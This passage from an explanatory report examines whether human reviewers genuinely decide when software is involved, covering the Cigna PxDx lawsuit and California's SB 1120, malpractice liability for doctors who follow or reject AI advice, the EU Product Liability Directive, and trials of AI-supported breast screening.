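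The patients lost on other points. Cigna produced evidence that three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, never had a claim denied through PxDx. Abdulhussein Abbas, one of the other three, left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), so only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remain.

| Claim | Ruling in March 2025 | Who still pursues it |
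|---|---|---|
| Payment of the denied benefits | Dismissed, because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment | Nobody |
| Breach of Cigna's duty to follow the plans | Can proceed | Dababneh and Rentsch |
| Unfair competition under California law | Can proceed | Dababneh |

The surviving claims challenge how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could win an order changing its review process without proving that it should have paid for any particular test. They also want Cigna to give up money it gained from that process, but Drozd has not decided whether they can have that remedy.

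Rentsch's part of the case shows how little a patient may learn from a notice. In 2016 he received a letter saying that PxDx had processed his insurance claim, but he says he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article in 2023. By then he was too late for two of his three legal claims. The third survived because its time limit depends on when he actually knew about the alleged breach.

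No court has yet decided how Cigna's doctors worked in practice. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its remaining company witness is due to testify in mid-October 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides propose that the patients ask on 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. A similar case under way in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*, shares much of the evidence. The California trial is set for 30 November 2027.

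### What California now requires of the reviewer

Drozd relied on the older licensing rule. California has since added more detailed requirements in SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the Act, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues, must make that decision after considering

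- what the patient's own doctor recommended
- the patient's medical history
- the patient's individual circumstances.

The software must also take individual circumstances into account and cannot rely only on data about groups of patients. Insurers have to review its performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it.

Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm". That denial would not help it much under SB 1120, which covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". A doctor who saw only two codes and a coverage policy would also struggle to satisfy the law, however long she studied them, because she would know almost nothing about the patient's history.

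SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many claims a doctor may handle in a day. It also leaves out many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to run the plan, and ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance law. An employee in such a plan would have to rely on what the plan promises about the reviewer, as the plaintiffs do in their ERISA claim.

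### Evidence that a reviewer really decided

Time per case is the easiest evidence to collect, since most systems log when a reviewer opens and closes a file. It is more useful for showing that a review was a sham than for proving that it was real. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who leaves a file open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. An average can also mislead, because a doctor who approves 99 claims in one second each and studies the hundredth for two minutes averages about two seconds per claim.

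The information the reviewer saw is usually stronger evidence. The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require reviewers to consider all the relevant data, and the ICO also expects them to weigh factors the software did not take into account. A reviewer who sees only the data the software used can repeat its calculation but will seldom find a reason to reject it. Cigna's doctors reportedly never opened the patient's file. Uber's reviewers may have seen plenty of trip data, but a detour could have had an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, that only the driver could give them.

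The Court of Appeal criticised Uber for leaving out its reviewers' qualifications. Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors, but that did not persuade Drozd that they had made the decisions. California now requires reviewers to be competent in the specific clinical issue, so a paediatrician may not be qualified to judge a test for diabetic nerve damage.

A reviewer also needs the authority to reject the output. Draft guidance that the Dutch regulator opened for consultation in March 2025 would require reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use it when a case calls for it, PPC Land reports. Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign a denial, but Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared, which would have made a doctor who stopped to read the files look slow. A court looking for this kind of pressure would do better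 to ask for targets and scorecards than for job descriptions.

Override records show whether reviewers used their authority. The spreadsheet that ProPublica saw listed how many PxDx claims each doctor had denied, and the March 2025 order doesn't say how often doctors rejected a proposed denial. If they had rejected even 1% as many as they approved, Cigna could point to about 3,000 such cases from those two months. It could also have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials using the patients' full records, to estimate how many wrong denials its own doctors had missed. Successful appeals are a less reliable measure of wrong denials because the few patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest.

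If the software is very accurate, even a careful reviewer would rarely override it, and her record might look like that of a lender that "draws strongly" on a score. Her company may therefore struggle to prove that its decisions were not solely automated, unless it can show from its files what reviewers looked up before they agreed.

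## Malpractice law and the doctor who follows or rejects an AI suggestion

A doctor seldom has to persuade a court, as Uber and Cigna did, that a person made the decision. If a patient is harmed after a doctor consults an AI tool, the court will normally assume that the doctor chose the treatment and ask whether that choice showed reasonable care. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) likewise states that physicians are accountable under American malpractice (medical negligence) law whether or not they used AI.

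### Why the patient sues the doctor or the hospital

A negligence claim against a doctor depends heavily on the standard of care, which the medical profession strongly influences. In England the main test comes from *Bolam* (1957). Doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and the convulsions injured him severely. He lost his claim because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. Since *Bolitho* (1997), courts can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis.

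Under these tests, a doctor is not negligent merely because a computer would have done better. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that this holds even when the tool outperforms the average doctor. She says a doctor must use or follow an AI tool only if an institution has validated it and she has enough information to judge its output for the patient in front of her. A tool can be better on average and still fail a minority of patients whose bodies or histories differ from those in its training data. Some lawyers warn that a radiologist could be liable for not using an accurate, affordable tool, which is a lower threshold than Berz's.

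American courts traditionally judged a doctor by what her colleagues customarily did. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that the restatement moves from custom towards reasonable care, so courts can consider evidence-based guidelines even where most doctors ignore them. A patient could therefore argue more easily that her doctor should have used a good tool before it became common.

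The hospital is often the better defendant because it has more money. It is liable for the carelessness of doctors it employs, but many American doctors work as independent contractors, and a patient may then have to show that the hospital itself was careless. Medical Economics lists validation, training and auditing of AI tools among a hospital's duties. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a non-AI lawsuit claiming that an Atlanta hospital harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

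The company that made the tool is harder to hold liable, partly because of the learned intermediary rule. Under this American rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device has to warn the doctor about its risks but usually does not have to warn the patient. Suppose the maker of a tool that detects brain bleeds warns in the manual that the tool often misses small ones in patients who have had brain surgery. If a radiologist ignores the warning and such a patient suffers a stroke, the patient's claim is against the radiologist. The maker can still be liable if its warning was inadequate, and the rule does not protect it from a claim that it designed the tool badly.

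Better warnings can therefore move more of the liability to the doctor. That is fair when she can act on the warning, as she can with a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. It is less fair when the warning is only that the tool misses 5% of bleeds, because she still doesn't know which scans to distrust.

### The trouble with treating software as a product

A patient injured by a faulty hip implant can sue its maker under product liability law, often without proving that the maker was careless. American courts have been reluctant to apply this law to software, mainly because software is not a tangible object. In one case outside medicine, a court also thought that holding an algorithm's developer liable might infringe free speech. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that claimants now argue that software should count as a product if it is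 built into a device or marketed as affecting clinical outcomes.

Even then, Mello and Guha found, a claimant has to explain how and why the software went wrong, not just show that its output was wrong. Most states also require her to show that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is difficult if she cannot inspect the model. Federal law blocks some state-law claims against makers of devices the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, but courts are still deciding which kinds of authorisation have this effect.

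The closest to a leading case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. A young man with a family history of congenital heart defects had his heart screened at a clinic in August 2015. HeartWise's software classified his results as "normal", his doctors followed that classification, and he died weeks later. According to testimony in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, no independent doctor reviewed the data before HeartWise returned the report, because the company left clinical judgment to the clinic.

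The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, reasoning that they should have scrutinised the software's result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the negligence claim against HeartWise because the company's licence gave the doctors the final decision and the company was not a healthcare provider under Alabama law. The clinic's human review thus gave HeartWise a defence, even though the doctors had allegedly just accepted the software's result.

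The software in *Sampson* applied set protocols, so the case may be a poor guide to disputes over a model that learned from millions of scans. There is little other case law. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions that dealt with physical injuries from software of any kind, inside or outside medicine. Few concerned AI specifically, and the courts did not clearly distinguish AI from older software. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI.

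### The four combinations

With so few judgments, most of the analysis has been prediction. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered AI advice that either matches standard care or departs from it, and a doctor who either follows or rejects that advice. If the patient comes to harm, their reading of the law gives these results:

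| AI advice | Doctor's response | Treatment the patient gets | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follows | Standard | No |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | Yes |
| Non-standard | Follows | Non-standard | Yes |
| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | No |

The last two columns would look the same if the doctor had never consulted the AI. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises the rule in the article by Price and colleagues: a doctor is liable only if she departs from the standard of care and an injury results. Price and colleagues also distinguished correct from incorrect advice, which makes eight scenarios, but that does not change the rule.

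They concluded that the legally safest use of AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions that doctors would have made anyway. Suppose a tool correctly recommends a higher dose of a cancer drug than the guidelines do. If the doctor gives the usual dose instead, the patient may die of a cancer that the higher dose would have controlled, but the doctor is not liable. If she follows the advice and the patient reacts badly, she may have to pay damages. The law would then give her a reason to reject suggestions that could improve on ordinary practice.

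According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected that doctors would be able to defend a departure from standard care by pointing to AI advice well before any doctor became liable for rejecting such advice.

### What mock jurors and German doctors made of them

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction on American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment she chose harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a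 third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The article appeared in September 2026, but participants answered in 2023 and 2024, when medical AI was less capable and less familiar.

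The study included German physicians because German courts do not use juries for malpractice claims. A judge appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the doctor was careless. The physicians imagined being that expert, and the members of the public imagined being jurors. All of them learned that the treatment had undoubtedly caused the harm, so the only question was whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

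| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A higher rating means that participants thought the decision more reasonable. (The article prints 60.07 for German physicians in the third row, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

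Price and colleagues were right about the first two rows. All four groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. But no group rated a doctor who rejected non-standard advice as significantly more reasonable than one who accepted it, although she should have been rated much more reasonable if only standard care mattered. The Americans in 2020 rated her significantly less reasonable, and the difference in the later groups could have been due to chance.

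Participants seem to have given some weight to both the AI's advice and the usual treatment. The American ratings from 2023 can be averaged to separate the two:

- Doctors who accepted the advice scored 5.31 on average and those who rejected it 4.89, a gap of 0.42.
- Doctors who gave the standard dose, with or without the AI's support, scored 5.24 and those who gave the other dose 4.95, a gap of 0.29.

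When the AI's advice is standard care, both the advice and medical custom favour accepting it. When the advice is non-standard, the two considerations conflict and roughly cancel out. Tobia and colleagues checked whether this result came from averaging two groups of participants, one that trusted AI and one that trusted custom. The ratings did not split into two clusters, and 77% of participants rated both factors at or above the midpoint for importance.

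Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German physicians used both factors too, but their data support this less strongly. The physicians clearly preferred accepting AI advice, but whether the dose was standard made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. Physicians who cared only about whether the doctor followed the AI could equally have produced this pattern, and a sample of 248 is too small to rule that out.

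The claim that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice are equivalent also rests on a broad definition of equivalence. Two ratings counted as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points for the Americans. Even the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice falls within that margin. For non-standard advice, the best estimate is a difference of 0.13 in favour of accepting it, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.14 in favour of rejecting it to 0.41 in favour of accepting it.

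The legal incentive to accept AI advice seems to have weakened so far, although Tobia and colleagues predicted that it would strengthen as AI became more common. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell by more than half, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Some of the fall may not be real, because the two surveys recruited people differently and worded the question slightly differently. The pattern did hold over time, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the fall also matters to a doctor deciding how much to worry.

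The story also favours accepting the advice. The patient always comes to harm, so the AI's advice looks good if the doctor rejected it and bad if the doctor accepted it. Participants were more forgiving of the doctor who shared the AI's mistake. A real patient's lawyer would benefit from the same hindsight, though, because patients don't sue when a doctor was right to reject the advice.

### Radiologists who dismiss a correct flag

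A doctor can look up the accepted standard for a chemotherapy dose, but a radiologist has to judge whether a scan shows a problem. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The cases varied in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI made mistakes.

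In the brain-bleed case, the jurors sided with the patient this often:

| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and they learned its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag fared much worse with jurors than one who had no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not clearly help her, since the six-point difference could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Agreeing helped more when jurors knew the tool's false omission rate, the share of its "clear" results that are wrong.

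Jurors may not realise how often a good tool raises false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed. A tool that detects 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans produces

40 × 0.90 = 36 correct flags

960 × 0.05 = 48 false flags

So 57% of the tool's flags are false, and a careful radiologist should dismiss more than half of them. Of the 916 scans it does not flag, four show a bleed, a false omission rate of about 0.4%. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged the bleed may think the radiologist ignored a nearly infallible warning. AJMC reports that jurors were also less likely to side with the patient when they learned the false discovery rate, which is 57% in this example.

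The extra risk of losing in court gives radiologists a reason to accept doubtful flags. Suppose a radiologist considers only her own interests, and a lost lawsuit is 50 times as costly to her as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. If p is the chance that a flag is right and v is her chance of losing if she wrongly dismisses it, she should order the follow-up when

50 × p × v > 1

If v is 56%, as it was without AI, she follows up any flag with more than a 3.6% chance of being right. If the AI's flag raises v to 75%, that threshold falls to 2.7%. The lower threshold will catch a few more bleeds, but about 97 of every 100 patients in the newly included group will have a scan they did not need. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, also says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the burden falls on patients, who face the anxiety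 and discomfort of follow-up tests.

Jurors are less likely to fault the radiologist if she can prove that she looked at the scan independently. In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team gave 282 mock jurors a case in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist disagreed. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care. When she had read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards, 53% thought so, close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment.

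The patient in the second version is no better off, because the radiologist still misses the bleed. But a first reading without the AI at least gives the radiologist a chance to form her own view, so the result rewards a sensible way of working. The extra reading also takes more of her time, which hospitals buy AI partly to save. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect her from liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

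### From a vignette to a verdict

These experiments measure what individuals think after reading a short story, usually without hearing any evidence. In an American trial, each side would call a medical expert, and the patient's expert might point out the grey patch the radiologist should have seen. The jurors would then discuss the case. An expert who testified that most careful doctors reject such AI advice could change the result, but Tobia and colleagues did not test expert testimony.

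A rating also can't be read directly as a verdict. In the later study, every average was above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Even the American doctor who rejected standard advice scored 4.74, so the average participant leaned towards thinking that a careful doctor could have done the same. The differences between the groups could matter a great deal in a close case but hardly at all in an obvious one. Bernstein's percentages are easier to relate to trials because his mock jurors had to choose a side, but they too decided alone.

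Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' views still matter because settlements depend on what the lawyers expect a jury to do. That is reasonable, although a lawyer might also settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of a trial.

The German physicians came from four university hospitals and had no case file to study, whereas a court-appointed expert would usually know the specialty well and write a detailed opinion. In England, a judge decides medical negligence claims without a jury and would apply the *Bolam* test. A doctor who followed non-standard AI advice and a doctor who rejected it could both avoid liability if a responsible body of doctors would support each of them for logical reasons.

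All the experiments also begin after the harm has happened, so they leave out how the doctor's decision affects the chance of harm. Her legal risk is the chance that she harms the patient multiplied by the chance that she is liable if she does. If rejecting the AI's advice halves the chance of harm and raises the chance of liability by a third, her overall risk still falls by a third. Doctors who are confident that the AI is wrong should therefore overrule it for their own sake as well as the patient's.

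Medical Economics advises doctors to note when an AI tool informs their thinking and to record their reasons when they disagree with it. Berz explains that English courts already expect an explanation from a doctor who departs from an established protocol, and may infer negligence if she has none.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in the radiologist's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the companies behind it, even though the operator had little control over how the system behaved. The captain of the USS John McCain was in a similar position.

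A radiologist may have no say in which AI tool her hospital buys and no way to see how it reaches its results. The developer decides how suspicious a scan must look before the tool flags it, and a manager decides how many scans she reads in an hour. If she misses a bleed, the patient sues her or the hospital. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both of Bernstein's experiments, told AJMC that software companies have little exposure and that practitioners are left "holding the bag".

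One reply is that somebody has to be answerable to the patient, and software cannot be. The threat of a claim also gives the doctor a reason to look at the scan instead of just accepting the tool's suggestion. If doctors were immune and software companies remained hard to sue, injured patients would bear the loss. Many doctors accept this responsibility. In focus groups described in *Medical Economics*, 18 American and European surgeons generally thought they would remain ultimately responsible when they used AI. Radiologists are more divided. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

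The reply justifies holding a doctor liable only for mistakes she could have caught. The doctors in *Sampson*, for example, had reason to look beyond the word "normal" because their patient had a family history of heart defects. Negligence law does not formally require a doctor to pay for an error that no careful doctor would have noticed, but jurors who know the right answer may still think she should have noticed it, especially if the AI did.

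Berz would keep the doctor legally responsible at the bedside but wants the organisations that design, approve and endorse a tool to do more to justify its use. If one of them failed to keep or disclose records that it controlled, a court could assume that the records would have counted against it. This assumption would help both the patient and a doctor whose hospital had switched on a tool without testing it.

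Contracts can also divide the cost of errors. Mello and Guha suggest that a hospital should make the developer pay for errors in the tool's output, while the hospital pays for errors caused by misuse. They think hospitals have the bargaining power to demand this because many developers are competing for their business and data. But the HeartWise licence did the opposite, and a small clinic may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

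### What the EU's new rules shift to makers

In the EU, suing the maker of an AI tool is about to become easier. The new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, including an AI model that runs on a remote server. An injured patient has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

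Several of its rules deal with problems that have defeated American claimants:

| Problem for the patient | Rule under the Directive |
|---|---|
| She cannot see how the tool works | If she has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses |
| The tool is too complex for her to prove what went wrong | A court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult and she shows that they are likely; the maker can rebut this |
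| The licence leaves the final decision to the doctor | The maker cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her |
| The doctor was careless too | The maker still owes her full compensation, and may try to recover a share from the doctor under national law |
| An update made the tool worse | The maker remains liable for defects in updates that it controls |

If the facts of *Sampson* arose in Germany with a tool sold under these rules, the family could sue the software company and the doctors together. The licence would not protect the company from the family's claim, though the family would still have to show that the tool was defective.

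A wrong output does not prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and that does not include catching every bleed. The maker's instructions and how doctors can be expected to use the tool both count. A maker could argue that it sold the tool as an aid, told doctors to check every result, and made it safe enough for that purpose. The patient could answer that busy doctors predictably accept results without much checking, so the maker should have designed for that. The doctor's review would then matter to the maker's liability as well as the doctor's.

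The Directive leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to national negligence law. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but has since withdrawn it, as Berz notes. The Directive's new rules do not apply in England. Even in Germany, a tool that a hospital installed in November 2026 generally stays under the old rules unless its maker later modifies it substantially, so two patients with the same injury could have different rights for years.

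## Breast screening, where AI has taken over part of the second reading

In all the malpractice cases above, a doctor was supposed to check the result. In breast screening, some researchers now propose that no doctor should look at most of the images. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal mammograms (breast X-rays). They have had software to help them since 1998, but for many years it did little good.

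### Computer-aided detection

In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms. The radiologist read the images first. The program then marked suspicious spots, and she looked at those again before making her decision, in case she had missed something. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, agreed to pay extra for it, and by 2008 radiologists were using such programs on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

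*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered about 429,000 mammograms from 222,000 women at 43 American centres. Seven of the centres introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. Their radiologists found about as many cancers after the change (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms) as before it (4.15). But specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so roughly 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women got a false alarm. Biopsies rose by about 20%.

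Those results came from early versions of the software used on film, but radiologists didn't find more cancers with it on digital mammograms either. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered about 626,000 digital mammograms from 324,000 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software. The 107 who worked both ways found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it.

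One explanation is that nearly all the marks were false. Suppose a program puts two false marks on each examination, 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the radiologist finds four of the five cancers by herself. To catch the fifth, she has to pick out one useful mark among about 2,000 false ones. Another is automation bias. Some radiologists may have looked less carefully where the software had marked nothing, which would explain why the same radiologists missed more cancers with the software than without it. The programs were also better at detecting specks of calcium than lumps.

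Older programs mostly looked for features that engineers had chosen, whereas newer systems learn from mammograms with known outcomes. The newer systems can also score a whole examination, so a screening programme can use the score to decide who reads it.

### How the Swedish trial replaced some second readings

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree or both suspect cancer, colleagues usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes this double reading as accurate but resource-intensive when radiologists are scarce. In Germany, double reading still found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

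Cancers found between screening rounds are called interval cancers. Some were visible on the last mammogram but the readers missed them, while others had not yet grown large enough to see.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace part of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

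The final results appeared in January 2026, when Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, sets them beside the trial's earlier findings:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
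| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants only) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If standard screening involves two readings per woman, the AI group needed about 1.1 on average, so roughly nine in ten women in that group had only one reader.

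The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial narrowly met its target. It showed that this way of reading is unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but did not settle whether it prevents interval cancers. The press release on ecancer nevertheless announced that AI reduces breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

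Sensitivity did rise significantly, but most of the rise comes from how researchers calculate it:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The AI group had 6.4 cancers found and 1.55 missed per 1,000 women, a sensitivity of 80.5%. If it had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. But some may never have caused trouble. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery the woman did not need.

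The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers also grow very slowly, and Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The number of interval cancers could have fallen only so far in any case. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the last screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases they saw nothing abnormal, even though they were now looking for abnormalities. If Sweden is similar, better human reading could have prevented at most about a third of the interval cancers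 there.

### A larger German study without random assignment

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every examination, and either or both could use AI software made by Vara, which employed some of the researchers.

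The software helped the radiologists in two ways. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these normal, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. This reverses the usual order of human review, because the radiologist decides first and the software checks her decision.

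The radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their minds after 1,077, or 48%. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know whether any of the women had cancer in the 1,156 cases where the radiologists rejected the warning, but plan to find out after two to three years of follow-up.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Those figures depend on a large statistical correction, because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the difficult ones. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group's recall rate was higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The researchers checked their method in several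 ways and got similar results, but the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Over half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in Sweden.

### Proposals to clear normal mammograms without a reader

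Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. Compared with standard reading, the workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. Almost all the benefit of AI remains in this calculation because radiologists found few cancers among the examinations tagged normal.

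A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot then tested such a system in Córdoba. In their AITIC study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, the AI strategy excluded low-risk examinations from human reading. These were about two-thirds of the total, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, reports that workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the limit the researchers had set.

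The extra recalls came from ordinary digital mammography, where the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 per 1,000, or about eight more recalls for each additional cancer detected. In digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a partly three-dimensional image, recalls and detection stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. Most tomosynthesis examinations can therefore go unread by humans without a visible drop in detection at screening, though cancers in the unread examinations may take years to appear.

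A Korean study, AI-STREAM, asked a more modest question. Korea has only one radiologist read each mammogram, and the researchers compared her results with and without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises it along with the Swedish trials. The four studies differ most in what happens to an examination that the AI considers low-risk:

| Study | Who reads an examination rated low-risk | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Change in reading workload |
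|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist | 6.4 and 5.0 | 44% lower |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 | Not measured directly |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | One radiologist, as before | 5.70 and 5.01 | One reader either way |
| AITIC, Spain | Nobody | 7.3 and 6.3 | 64% lower |

Only the Spanish study supports removing the reader, and only for examinations that the software rates low. MASAI is sometimes cited as support for this too. Fredrik Strand, senior author of an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, told AuntMinnie after that study that AI could now "assist and replace" radiologists' readings, and he mentioned MASAI as further evidence. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98. But two radiologists had also read every examination, so the researchers calculated the AI-alone result from the same women's records.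 Radiologists also discussed the suspicious examinations before any woman was recalled.

Laboratory comparisons can overstate how ready AI is to work alone. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, mentions a system that did better than 61% of 101 radiologists in such a comparison. When researchers instead compared AI with radiologists' readings from routine screening, the two performed about equally well.

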